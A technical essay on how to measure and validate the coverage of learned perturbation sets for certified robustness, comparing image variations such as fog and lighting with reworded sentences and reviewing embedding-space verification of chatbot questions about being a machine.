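A perturbation set that contains every possible image covers every variation with no error, as Locus Lab points out. It is also useless, because a guarantee over it would require the classifier to give every image the same label.

A learned set can have a milder form of the same fault, called over-inclusion. Suppose the latent ball for a photograph of a 30 km/h sign contains a foggy picture of an 80 km/h sign. The guarantee then requires the classifier to read that 80 as a 30. Measuring coverage can't detect this problem, because adding images to a set never lowers its coverage. A coverage figure therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how much the set wrongly contains.

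Research on generative models measures both recall and precision for the same reason. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) defines recall as the probability that a random real image is within the range of images the generator can produce, and precision as the probability that a random generated image is within the range of real ones. Coverage is a form of recall in which each input has its own set. The set of all images has full recall but almost no precision. High precision is still not enough for a worst-case guarantee, which also depends on images that random draws rarely produce. *Style Generator Inversion for Image Enhancement and Animation* (2019) defines a stricter property, compactness, which requires every valid latent vector to produce an image of the intended kind.

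### Average and worst-case distance

Wong and Kolter report two companion measures. The expected approximation error is the average distance from x̃ to random members of the set:

E[ D(μ(x) + u·σ(x)) ], where u is a standard normal draw restricted to ‖u‖ ≤ ε.

The over-approximation error is the distance to the worst point in the ball:

max over ‖u‖ ≤ ε of D(μ(x) + u·σ(x)).

They look for the worst point with 50 gradient steps from a random start. The search can miss it, so the reported figure is a lower bound.

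| Held-out variations | Searched approximation error | Expected error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotated, moved and skewed | 0.11 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, corrupted | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.17 |
| Scenes under other lighting | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.13 |

The lighting row gives 0.049 as the average and 0.13 as the worst case. The paper's appendix lists them the other way around, but its headings appear to be swapped, because the paper's summary table also gives 0.049 as the average.

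Neither measure isolates over-inclusion. The expected error compares random members with one particular variation, so when the target is fog, it penalises the set for containing frost. This can be misleading, as it is for the generators that add noise to digits. In standardised units, the unaltered digit has an error of about 0.32. The error between two independent samples of the noise is twice that, so a generator that reproduced the noise perfectly would have an expected error of about 0.63. Wong and Kolter's two generators both scored 0.32, which is lower than the perfect generator's error but is the same as a generator would score by adding no noise.

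The expected error also gives almost no information about the radius. For the photographs, nearly all random draws already lie well inside the ball, so doubling the radius would add an enormous region without changing the expected error.

A large worst-case error is not necessarily a fault either. A digit rotated 45 degrees to the left and the same digit rotated 45 degrees to the right both belong in the set, but their strokes hardly overlap, so the pixel distance between them is large. A blank frame has an error of about 0.52 for these digits, and two digits of average size with no overlap would differ by about twice that, or 1.04. Legitimate transformations can therefore produce an error as large as the reported worst case of 1.03.

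A low worst-case error can even be a bad sign. For a typical noisy digit, the farthest digit within the permitted noise is about 2.2 standardised units away, but the two learned sets had worst cases of only 0.65 and 0.35. Wong and Kolter suggest that the generator with the lower figure is limiting the size of its set, but the true set is much larger than either learned set.

The photograph results lack a reference point, which is the largest distance between two real corrupted copies of the same picture. If the fog and contrast copies differ by 0.17, the worst generated image is no farther away than a real variation. Researchers could compute the largest real distance from the dataset without the generator.

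### Why training does not limit the worst case

Training minimises an average error over the encoder's draws, but a function with a low average can still have a very high peak. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a triangular spike of height a, which falls to zero at a distance of 1/a² on either side. Its average under a standard normal distribution is at most 1/a, so the average approaches zero as the peak grows without limit. With a = 100, the average is below 0.01.

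The sides of that spike have a slope of a³, or one million, which is probably too steep for a trained network. But in a ball with hundreds of dimensions, a much wider region could produce bad images and never be sampled during training.

Their Theorem 2 instead bounds the expected squared error over the prior, cut off at radius r, by Theorem 1's error bound multiplied by a constant H. This constant grows exponentially with r and the KL bounds Kᵢ, and it is so large here that the bound is useless. With the photographs' average KL divergence spread evenly over 500 dimensions and r chosen to contain half the prior's probability, the proof's formula gives an H with more than 70,000 digits. The measured expected error is only about 25 times Theorem 1's error bound.

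Wong and Kolter consider some gap between the two theorems desirable, because a set whose average member had to be close to one particular variation would contain little else. Neither theorem rules out unrealistic members, since Theorem 1 concerns one good member and Theorem 2 concerns an average. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* therefore claims more than the theorems prove when it says they guarantee that members of the set are realistic approximations of the true shift.

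### Testing with images that are not variations

A more direct test is to run the coverage search on mismatched pairs, each made of an input x and an image w that is not a variation of it. The search looks in the ball for a match to w, with the same radius, tolerance and number of steps as for real pairs. The false coverage is the share of mismatched pairs for which it succeeds. If a set covers 90% of real variations, that is evidence that the generator has learned them when the false coverage is 2%, but hardly any evidence when it is 85%.

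The simplest choice of w is a corrupted copy of a different photograph. Testing with it would detect a generator that can produce any image regardless of x. For a robustness guarantee, it matters more whether the ball contains near misses, such as the same street in the same fog with a different number on the sign.

If a test accepts near misses, averaging the error over the whole photograph can hide a difference confined to a small patch. Suppose the altered object occupies an 8 × 8 patch of a 32 × 32 photograph, and the mean squared difference within the patch is 0.08. Over the whole photograph, the mean squared difference is only 0.08/16 = 0.005. A tolerance of 0.005 is too loose to tell the two objects apart, because a perfect foggy copy of the original would count as a match for the altered picture even though the generator has not reproduced the new object. The tester should therefore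 measure the error within the patch as well.

A weak search also understates false coverage, which makes the set look more selective than it is. The control therefore needs several random starts, as with the unseen corruptions.

Wong and Kolter do not run this control. Their six measures all use true pairs, and no other published test of a learned perturbation set appears to include it. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) run a similar control in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They take regions of a language model's internal representations that are meant to contain harmful prompts, and check them against 100 held-out harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. Testing one mismatched image for each of Wong and Kolter's test photographs would require 10,000 searches, a twelfth of the number they ran for coverage.

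### Can the latent vector carry the target image?

The control would also show whether the latent vector can carry a copy of the target, a shortcut that the KL penalty discourages. The latent space has 128 dimensions for digits, 256 for lighting and about 500 for the corrupted photographs, which may be enough to encode much of an image.

The KL penalty limits this for real pairs. The photographs' average KL is 69.3 nats, or about 100 bits, so on average the latent vector can carry at most that much information about x̃ beyond what x provides. Identifying one of 12 corruptions takes less than 4 bits, which leaves room for details such as the positions of snowflakes, but a faithful copy of a whole photograph would probably take well over a thousand bits.

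However, this limit applies to the encoder's distributions on real pairs, whereas the coverage search can choose any point in the ball. The photograph decoder turns the latent vector into a 32 × 32 map, the same size as the picture, and processes it alongside x. This map could hold a rough grey copy of an unrelated image. The control would measure whether the decoder reproduces that copy.

Other generators can reproduce images far outside their training data. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) reports good reconstructions of handwritten characters from alphabets absent from the generator's training data. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) found latent vectors that made a StyleGAN generator trained on human faces reproduce images of cats, dogs, cars and paintings reasonably well. They searched an extended latent space, with 18 × 512 numbers per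 vector, because the ordinary 512-number space gave poor results.

Their distances suggest that a radius can help. Starting the search from the average face, they measured how far the final latent vectors were from it:

| Target image | Average distance from the average face |
|---|---|
| Human faces | 31 |
| Cats | 71 |
| Dogs | 75 |
| Cars | 83 |
| Paintings | 104 |

Shifted, rotated or resized faces had lengths between 38 and 49. A radius of 50 would include these faces and exclude the typical cat, though the collection had only 25 images. Without a limit on length, a low reconstruction error would not have been evidence that the target was a face. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about using reconstruction error to recognise abnormal data.

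The closest experiments to the mismatched-pair control come from video models with a very similar structure. In these models, an encoder takes the current and next frames and outputs a latent vector, and a decoder predicts the next frame from the current frame and that vector. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) warns that the vector may represent the next frame itself instead of the change between frames.

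Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, tested whether their models simply copy the next frame. They spliced the ends of unrelated videos together, so that the next frame showed a different scene. The prediction error rose to between 2.0 and 2.5 times its normal level, and they conclude that none of the models simply copies the next frame. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, found the opposite in another model when they gave the encoder a next frame in which a different robot made the same movement. The prediction resembled this substituted frame, although the decoder's current frame showed the original robot. The squared error was about 5 times higher than for ordinary predictions when measured against the original robot's next frame, but only about 1.5 times higher when measured against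 the substituted frame.

The models and data differ, so the two results don't conflict. They suggest testing perturbation sets with both unrelated scenes and near misses, because a generator that fails to copy a whole scene might still copy one object. Both experiments also relied on the encoder's proposal, and a search through the latent space might have found better matches. So even Garrido and colleagues' result doesn't show that a latent ball would exclude the unrelated scenes.

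### The price of a larger radius

Enlarging the ball lowers accuracy under attack even if every added image is a real variation. If the added images are not real variations, this loss brings no benefit. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner) cites earlier findings that training for robustness to an unsuitable kind of perturbation easily lowers ordinary accuracy as well.

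Wong and Kolter's results for the corrupted photographs show the price:

| How the classifier trained | Real corrupted photographs | Attack at radius 2.7 | Attack at radius 3.9 | Attack at radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the worst members of the set | 90.3% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |
| On random members of the set | 90.5% | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On the corrupted copies themselves | 87.7% | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |

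They measured approximation error at the full radius of 28 but report no accuracy under attack beyond 10.2. The coverage and robustness results therefore describe different sets, and it is unknown how much accuracy a model would lose to attacks at the full radius.

It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from over-inclusion. A ball of radius 2.7 contains only a quarter of the encodings, but for more than half of the test photographs it contains images that the classifier trained on corrupted copies misclassifies. These images could be realistic blends of corruptions that the dataset lacks, or images that no real corruption would produce. Wong and Kolter show a few attacks at radius 10.2 and judge them reasonable corruptions.

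The share of photographs for which the classifier gets all 12 corruptions right would help to separate the two causes. It is a fairer comparison with the attack result than the 90.3%, which is an average over the corruptions, because an attack succeeds if it finds a single bad image. That share could be anywhere from 0% to 90.3%. If it is 60%, real corruptions alone could account for most of the drop to 55.6%. If it is 85%, most of the drop comes from generated images that the dataset doesn't contain, and those are the ones to inspect for over-inclusion.

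For lighting, Wong and Kolter do report accuracy at the full radius of 17. Their most robust model labelled the material of 41.7% of pixels correctly under real lighting, 39.4% under attack at radius 7.35 and 35.4% under attack at radius 17. At the full radius, the attacks begin to produce dark shadows that obscure objects. Real lamps also cast such shadows, so the shadows alone don't prove that the set contains too much. Comparing each attack with the 25 real photographs of the same scene would at least show whether any of the recorded lamps casts a similar shadow.

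## Why coverage is harder to check for reworded sentences

The definition of coverage also works for text. The input x is a sentence, x̃ is a held-out rewording of it, and the perturbation set consists of generated sentences.

A guarantee over such a set would be useful for chatbots that have to disclose that they are machines. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, note that lawmakers have proposed requiring this. A chatbot would then have to recognise when a user asks whether it is a machine, in any wording from "Are you a Robot?" to "Am i texting to a real human?"

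The argument that coverage is harder to check for sentences than for photographs has five premises, and some are much stronger than others.

### Premise 1: There is no agreed distance between sentences

There are three obvious distances for sentences. Under exact match, two sentences match only if they are identical word for word. Edit distance is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sentence into the other. Embedding distance is the distance between the sentences' embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to them.

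Here is how a rewording and a reversal compare with "The bridge is safe for lorries":

| Sentence | Exact match | Edit distance | Embedding distance (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heavy trucks can cross without danger" | No | 6 | 2.6 to 10.3 |
| "The bridge is not safe for lorries" | No | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows the typical pattern from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), not a measurement of these sentences. The paper compared full rewordings and reversals of 20 sentences using nine encoder configurations, and the reversal was closer to the original in all 180 comparisons. Any tolerance on edit or embedding distance that accepts the rewording in the table would therefore accept the reversal too.

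Coverage is harder to check for reworded sentences because rewording can replace nearly every word, while reversing a sentence's meaning takes only a word or two. In Frias's collection, reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, and full rewordings shared about 6%. Frias also audited a deployed safety check meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. The check approved all 15 faithful rewrites, but also all 56 that changed the meaning. One of those changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug". Its cosine similarity to the original was 0.96 (identical directions score 1), and the alarm was set to go off only below 0.60.

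In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed only in the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98 instead of lowering it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes such results to embeddings that mostly reflect the topic. For example, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are both about the colour of a horse.

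Small errors in pixels are usually harmless compared with small errors in wording. If a decoder gets every pixel of a bridge slightly wrong, the result is a slightly blurred bridge. A small error can change what an image means, for example by altering a digit on a road sign, but the pixels in that small patch have to change together. In a sentence, the smallest possible error is one word, and adding or dropping a word like "not" can reverse the meaning.

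Embeddings can also place sentences with the same meaning far apart. *PSF-Med* (2026) studied rewordings of questions about medical images. Rewordings that used a negation but kept the clinical meaning were the farthest from the original questions, and they changed the tested models' answers 39.4% of the time. A strict tolerance would exclude these rewordings, which cause the most trouble.

Better encoders can do part of the job. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest encoders gave the paraphrase the higher similarity 79–90% of the time, where chance is 50%. But the best cut-off depended on how many words the sentences shared. It moved by between 0.11 and 0.56 on the cosine scale, so no single tolerance worked well for both close and distant wordings. (These are small samples, with ten pairs of each type per task.)

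The distance must reflect differences in wording, because the generator is supposed to reproduce those differences. A distance that measured only meaning, even perfectly, would be zero between x and any true rewording of it, so a set containing only x would cover every rewording.

Exact match detects any difference in wording. It suits text better than images because a text decoder can reproduce a sentence exactly. Its tolerance is zero, so a covered sentence belongs to the perturbation set, and a guarantee for that set applies to the sentence directly.

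Exact match is harsh, since a generator that writes "trucks" where the held-out sentence has "lorries" gets no credit. Coverage is harder to check for reworded sentences at every tolerance above zero, but a tester can avoid this difficulty by reporting exact match first. A second figure could then include near matches whose meaning a person has checked.

### Premise 2: The output jumps, so gradient search loses its signal

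A text decoder computes a score for every word in its vocabulary and outputs the word with the highest score. The scores change smoothly as the latent vector moves, but the output word changes only when another word's score becomes the highest.

Suppose the latent vector is a single number u, and the decoder finishes "The bridge is …" with whichever word scores higher, "safe", which always scores 2, or "sound", which scores u. The held-out sentence ends in "sound", so the edit distance is 1 when u is below 2 and 0 when u is above 2. The slope at u = 0 is zero, so a search that starts there gets no information about whether to raise or lower u. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) states more generally that the derivative of picking the highest score is zero almost everywhere.

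Trained decoders show the same plateaus and jumps. In *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) adapted small language models to compress a text into a fixed-size block of numbers and then reconstruct it. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to these numbers, one model's output was almost unchanged. Its word similarity to the noiseless output was 0.9994. The similarity fell to 0.85 at a standard deviation of 1.5, and to 0.26 at 2.

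A jump can also reverse the meaning. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) decoded points along a straight line through the latent space of a sentence autoencoder. One step changed the output from "i want to be with you" to "i do n't want to be with you".

The usual way around the flat slope is to search on probabilities instead of written words. In the example, the standard conversion from scores to probabilities (softmax) gives "sound" a probability of 12% at u = 0, 27% at u = 1 and 50% at u = 2. This rises steadily, so the search knows to increase u. For a whole sentence, it maximises

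log p(x̃ | z, x) = Σ log p(x̃ₜ | x̃₁, …, x̃ₜ₋₁, z, x),

where x̃ₜ is the t-th token of the held-out sentence. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) kept a language model fixed and used gradient search to find a single input vector that would make it write a given text. With Llama 3.1 8B, they succeeded on every text they tried, including all 60 in their three main collections. The search took about 150 steps on average for texts of 100 characters and about 700 for texts of 1,000 characters, compared with the 50 steps that Wong and Kolter used for images. Smaller models did worse, and GPT-2 reproduced none of the 20 longer English texts.

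The search still has to end with decoding, because the average probability can be good even when the model gets a word wrong. When Pathak and colleagues doubled the number of trainable parameters in one kind of adapter, the average loss per token fell from 0.083 to 0.012, but the share of texts that the model reproduced exactly also fell, from 30.6% to 0.4%. The loss measures each prediction given the correct preceding text, but when the model generates text, an early mistake becomes part of the context for every later word.

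The total loss is more informative than the average. If −log p(x̃ | z, x) is below log 2, or about 0.69, then every token of x̃ has a probability above one half. No other token can be more likely at any step, so a decoder that always picks the most likely token produces x̃ exactly.

This method needs a target sentence whose words are known. If the tolerance is on embedding distance instead, the search has to track how the decoder's word choices affect the finished sentence. One can replace each choice with a weighted mixture of words, controlled by a temperature. At a low temperature, the mixture is close to a real choice, but the gradient estimates vary a lot between random draws, as *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explains.

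Sampling avoids gradients. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. It draws random points from a thin shell around a starting latent vector, decodes them, and moves to a wider shell if the classifier gets none of them wrong. The same method could search for a held-out rewording, but it is only practical when the target region is large or the latent space has few dimensions. If the right sentence took up half of the range in each of 32 dimensions, only one random draw in 4.3 billion would hit it.

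Discrete output therefore makes the search slower but doesn't prevent it. The more serious problem is that an unrestricted search can find vectors even for text that isn't a rewording. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) found single vectors from which Llama 3.1 8B generated up to 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose with at least 99% correct. They could also make it generate 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. Finding a vector for a sentence is therefore no evidence that the sentence is a rewording. As with images, that depends on whether the vector lies within a ball of limited radius, and neither experiment imposed such a limit.

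### Premise 3: The encoder can suggest a radius of zero

Text decoders generate each word from the words before it, so a good one can produce fluent sentences without using the latent vector. The KL penalty in training also discourages using it, so the trained decoder may ignore it. This is called posterior collapse, which *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) defines as the state in which the encoder's distribution equals the prior for every input.

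Suppose a generator of rewordings has collapsed and we test it on 1,000 held-out pairs. The encoder's mean equals the prior's centre for every pair, so every encoding has length zero. Setting the radius to the longest encoding length, or to any quantile of the lengths, then gives a radius of zero. The ball is a single point, and all 1,000 encodings are inside it. Counting the encodings inside the ball would give 100% coverage, even though the set for each input contains only one sentence.

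That sentence may well be a copy of x, since the decoder can see x. Exact match would then give 0% coverage, because none of the held-out rewordings matches x exactly. A perfect measure of meaning would give 100%, which would wrongly suggest that coverage is good. Proving robustness would also be easy, since the classifier would have to get only one sentence right.

Collapse is common. Bowman and colleagues report that most of their training runs without special measures ended with a KL term of zero. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) found that a sentence autoencoder trained without such measures produced nearly the same sentence from different latent vectors.

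Partial collapse is harder to notice. Bowman and colleagues' standard model on newspaper text kept a KL term of 2 nats after they had taken measures against collapse. That is enough information to choose between about seven equally likely alternatives. It also limits the root-mean-square encoding length to 2, so the suggested radius could look reasonable even though the latent vector controls very little. (For the corrupted photographs, the KL term was 69.3.)

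There are several remedies:

- Annealing starts with no KL penalty and raises it gradually, so the decoder learns to use the latent vector before this becomes costly. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (2019) notes that this is often not enough by itself.
- Word dropout hides some of the preceding words from the decoder during training, so it has to get more from the latent vector. When Bowman and colleagues hid all of them, the model stopped writing grammatical sentences.
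- A floor under the KL term removes the reward for reducing it further. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, set a floor of 0.5 for each latent dimension. Some dimensions had collapsed without it, although the penalty's weight was only 0.001.
- A target for the KL term penalises departures in either direction. *The Neglected Sibling* (2021) gives the formula, which replaces the KL term with its absolute difference from a chosen constant.

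The last remedy shows that the radius may carry little information about the rewordings themselves. If training meets a target of 10 nats, the root-mean-square encoding length can't exceed about 4.5, however varied the training sentences are.

Autoencoders have meanwhile become much better at rebuilding text. Bowman and colleagues' model turned "we looked out at the setting sun" into "they were laughing at the same time". Ten years later, Shao and colleagues compressed four tokens at a time into 128 numbers and recovered more than 99.9% of tokens, even after adding substantial noise. Pathak and colleagues' best model reproduced word for word 97.4% of 500 unseen news texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and 82.4% of texts written by another language model, GPT-4o.

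These results show that a latent vector can store a text, which is the counterpart of a low reconstruction error for images, but not that a ball around x contains its rewordings. Pathak and colleagues' autoencoder receives the text it has to reproduce, and its latent block has 229,376 numbers, so it can store a copy. The published spread of these numbers implies a root-mean-square encoding length of about 465. A ball of that radius around the centre would contain texts on every subject in the test set.

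The encoder's radius can be badly misleading, but this is the easiest of the five problems to detect. Decoding a few hundred points from the ball and counting the distinct sentences is enough. The score λ described earlier, the length of the shortest latent vector that produces the held-out variation, does not have this problem. With exact match, a collapsed generator that only copies x gets an infinite score on every pair.

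### Premise 4: There is no list of rewordings to sample from

If a sentence has ten places where any of three words would do, such as "big", "large" and "sizeable", it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible wordings, even with the word order fixed. With 19 such places, it has more than a billion.

Numbers like these are realistic. The correct translations of a foreign sentence are all rewordings of each other. *HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012) introduced a tool that lets annotators write down all of these translations in compact form, and found that ordinary sentences have billions.

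Collecting rewordings from people hardly makes a dent in this. Suppose 500 people each reword the same sentence. Of the rewordings they produce, 480 occur once and 10 occur twice, so there are 490 different ones. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next person will write something new:

P(new) ≈ N₁ / n = 480 / 500 = 96%,

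where n is the number of rewordings collected and N₁ is the number that occur exactly once.

If we remove one of the 500 rewordings at random, the other 499 lack it exactly when it occurs only once, which has a probability of 480/500. The next person's rewording relates to the 500 in nearly the same way as the removed one does to the 499, so the probability that the 500 lack it is also about 480/500.

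A perturbation set of all 490 collected rewordings would therefore cover only about 4% of new ones by exact match, so to cover more, a generator has to produce wordings that nobody collected.

It doesn't follow that nobody can measure coverage. Coverage is a share, and a random sample can estimate a share without a complete list, just as an opinion poll doesn't need to interview everyone. If the set covers 400 of 500 randomly drawn rewordings, its coverage is about 80%, with a 95% margin of about 3.5 percentage points. The margin is the same whether the sentence has 59,049 rewordings or a billion. (This applies to one input sentence. A claim about sentences in general also needs a sample of inputs, just as the lighting test needed many scenes.)

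However, sampling can't establish that the set is complete. As with the lighting scenes, 299 successes in a row would support a claim of only 99% coverage. With 59,049 equally likely wordings, the remaining 1% is about 590 sentences. A classifier could fail on any of them, which a worst-case guarantee is meant to rule out.

It is also hard to find a good source of random draws. People who are paid to reword a sentence may write differently from people who want to know whether they are talking to a machine. A language model can supply as many rewordings as needed, but a test on these measures coverage of what that model tends to produce.

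Coverage is easier to check for simulated fog than for reworded sentences, because the program that adds the fog can produce any number of foggy copies of a photograph, at any density, and also defines what counts as fog for the test. Someone who doubts a coverage figure can generate another 10,000 pairs overnight. With human rewordings, each additional pair takes a person's time. This difficulty is a strong objection to any claim of complete coverage, but a weaker one to an estimate that names its source of rewordings.

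### Premise 5: Someone has to judge whether a pair means the same

A program that adds fog to a photograph produces a correct pair by construction. With sentences, somebody has to decide whether x̃ is a rewording of x, and people can reasonably disagree. "You must fast before the test" and "You should fast before the test" may mean the same thing to a patient who intends to comply, but a lawyer would probably read the first as a requirement and the second as a recommendation.

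Automatic rewording makes mistakes too. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, the language model Vicuna had to rephrase a message that ended by asking whether the other party was human. It produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks this.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 held-out pairs are wrong in this way, and consider two generators:

| | Covers of the 900 true rewordings | Covers of the 100 wrong pairs | Reported coverage |
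|---|---|---|---|
| Careful generator | 810 (90%) | 0 | 81.0% |
| Loose generator | 765 (85%) | 80 | 84.5% |

The careful generator covers more true rewordings and leaves out every sentence that means something else. But the loose generator has higher reported coverage, because it includes sentences that are wrongly labeled as rewordings and the test counts them as correct. Wrong labels therefore add noise and also hide when a generator includes sentences it shouldn't.

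In general, if a share w of the pairs is wrong, then

reported coverage = (1 − w) · c + w · f,

where c is the coverage of true rewordings and f is the share of wrong pairs that the set covers. If w is 10% and reported coverage is 81%, c could be anywhere from 79% to 90%, depending on f. Estimating f doesn't require checking every pair again. It is enough for careful annotators to re-examine a random sample of the covered pairs and another of the uncovered ones.

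Wrong pairs also distort the calibration of the radius. For 90% coverage, the conformal rule takes the 901st smallest λ score among these 1,000 pairs. If the careful generator could reproduce all 900 true rewordings at some radius but none of the wrong ones, the 901st score would be infinite, and the rule would give no usable radius even though the generator has no fault.

Using several annotators reduces mistakes. If three annotators each independently mislabel 10% of pairs, a majority vote is wrong on only 2.8%. But mistakes are not independent when the sentence is ambiguous, as with "must" and "should". Keeping only unanimous pairs would remove most of these cases, though it might also remove unusual wordings that real users would write.

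It is often better to ask annotators a narrower question than whether two sentences mean exactly the same thing. A guarantee about a classifier requires only that both sentences have the same correct label, and annotators can probably agree more easily on, for example, whether a message asks if the chatbot is human. For a school mathematics problem, they can solve both versions and compare the answers. Checking that two versions have the same meaning is therefore a serious problem for open-ended instructions, where a small change in obligation or quantity matters, but much less of a problem for tasks with clear answers.

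### Real photographs have no complete list either

Coverage looks easier to check for images partly because some tests use variations generated by software. Wong and Kolter's lighting photographs are real, but they sample only 25 directions, and nobody has a list of all the ways lamps, windows and passing clouds can light a room.

When only exact matches count, the Good–Turing estimate is even worse for real photographs than for sentences. No two photographs are likely to be identical in every pixel, so each one in a collection occurs once, and the next will almost surely be new. Photographs are still easier to test, because a small tolerance lets a new photograph of a foggy street match a very similar generated one.

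Pairs of real photographs also need some judgement. Cars move between a clear morning and a foggy one, and someone may put up a new sign, so a person has to decide whether the two pictures still show the same scene for the purposes of classification.

Software can produce 59,049 versions of a sentence from a template with ten slots and three interchangeable words in each. Any two versions have the same meaning if the words really are interchangeable in that sentence. But a test on these versions, like a test on simulated fog, measures coverage only of the variations that somebody thought to program.

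## What has been measured for sentences

Researchers have tested coverage for sentences in two ways. One test checks whether a region of embedding space contains the embedding of an unseen rewording. The other checks whether a generator can write that rewording.

Checking whether a region covers a sentence is much easier. A sentence classifier usually works on the embedding, so a verifier can try to prove that the classifier gives the right label to every vector in a region. The proof applies to a new sentence if the sentence's embedding lies inside the region. Checking this requires no search that could fail, and it needs no tolerance because, if the embedding is inside, the proof applies to that exact sentence.

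The drawback is that nobody can tell directly which sentences a region contains. An encoder turns every sentence into a vector, but most vectors don't correspond to any sentence, so a proof may apply to infinitely many vectors in a region that contains only one real sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap, a term they also use when an encoder places sentences with different meanings close together.

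### Boxes around embedded sentences

Casadio and colleagues measured how many sentences such regions contain, using 3,400 questions about whether the other party is a machine and 989 medical queries. They embedded each sentence as a vector of 30 numbers and built two kinds of region. A cube is centered on the original sentence's embedding and extends the same distance along every axis. A box is the smallest rectangular region that contains the embeddings of the original and several altered versions.

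Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with the original at (0.10, 0.40) and two altered versions at (0.14, 0.38) and (0.08, 0.45). The box would run from 0.08 to 0.14 in the first number and from 0.38 to 0.45 in the second. A new rewording at (0.12, 0.47) would fall outside.

For the robot questions, they built boxes from six kinds of word change, such as deleting a word or changing a verb's tense. For the medical queries, they used rewrites from Polyjuice, a language model that generates variants of a sentence. They then generated 144,500 altered robot questions and 11,209 altered medical queries as a test, and counted how many fell inside at least one region. They call this share generalisability. They also ran two verifiers, ERAN, which relies on approximations, and Marabou, which is exact. The results for a classifier with ordinary training were:

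| Regions | Altered robot questions inside | Robot regions verified (ERAN / Marabou) | Altered medical queries inside | Medical regions verified (ERAN / Marabou) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes extending 0.005 each way | 1.95% | 88.67% / – | 0.09% | 97.86% / – |
| Cubes extending 0.05 each way | 38.47% | 0.00% / 1.79% | 28.49% | 5.00% / 37.96% |
| Boxes from word changes | 47.67% | 1.80% / 11.69% | – | – |
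| Boxes from Polyjuice rewrites | – | – | 28.74% | 50.09% / 61.57% |
| One large box for all the questions or queries | 50.91% | 0.00% / – | 37.13% | 0.00% / – |

The tiny cubes are easy to verify because they contain very few sentences. The medical ones contain 10 of the 11,209 altered queries, so the 97.86% proof success rate applies to little more than the original sentences. Larger regions contain more sentences, but the verifiers can prove much less about those regions.

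Shape matters as well as size. The word-change boxes have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, but they contain more of the altered questions, and Marabou verified over six times as many of them. For the medical queries, nearly all the gain is in verification. The Polyjuice boxes have 200 times the volume of the larger cubes but contain only 28 more altered queries.

Training the classifier on the worst points found in the boxes raised Marabou's success rate to 45.12% for the word-change boxes and 82.24% for the Polyjuice boxes. The share of sentences inside the boxes didn't change, because it depends only on the boxes.

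That share therefore includes sentences in regions that no verifier could prove anything about. The large box contains half of the altered robot questions but provides no guarantee for them. Casadio and colleagues write as if the 47.67% all lay in verified boxes, but most of the word-change boxes failed verification. If the verified boxes contain a proportional share of the sentences, the guarantee covers about 6% of the altered robot questions with ordinary training and about 22% with the special training.

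### Typing errors, copies and neighbouring boxes

Hardly any of the altered robot questions is a rewording in the usual sense. The test used five kinds of typing error, such as "Are you a robt?", and the six word changes, which produce sentences like "Can u tell me if you is a chatbot?" None of the eleven replaces a word with a synonym or restructures the sentence. Negation, one of the word changes, usually makes a bad rewording, but "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" should still get the same answer.

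A chatbot should cope with typing errors, but the 47.67% is not evidence that boxes built around "Are you a robot?" would contain "Am I speaking with a person?"

The boxes and the test also share the six word changes, which can produce identical sentences. "Are you a robot?" has one verb, so negating it, changing its tense or changing its number gives the same result every time. A random deletion or repetition picks the same one of four words a quarter of the time, and a random swap picks the same one of three neighbouring pairs a third of the time. If the eleven kinds are equally common, about 35% of this question's test sentences are copies of sentences that its box contains by construction. (Longer questions would have fewer copies. Casadio and colleagues don't mention removing them.)

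A test sentence also counts as covered if it lands in any box, even one built around a different question. This rule is right for a filter that flags questions about being a machine, because all the boxes have the same label. But it doesn't measure coverage for a perturbation set S(x), where only the box around x counts.

A rough calculation suggests that the difference could be large. Suppose a box comes from seven embeddings and a new one comes from the same distribution. In any one coordinate, the new embedding lies between the smallest and largest of the seven with probability 6/8. If the 30 coordinates were independent, the probability of lying inside on all of them would be

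0.75³⁰ ≈ 0.02%.

The coordinates surely aren't independent, so the real share is higher, but copies and neighbouring boxes probably account for much of the 47.67%. The larger cubes reach 38.47% without using any altered sentences, so many of the changes must also barely move the embedding. Removing copies and counting only each sentence's own box would separate these explanations.

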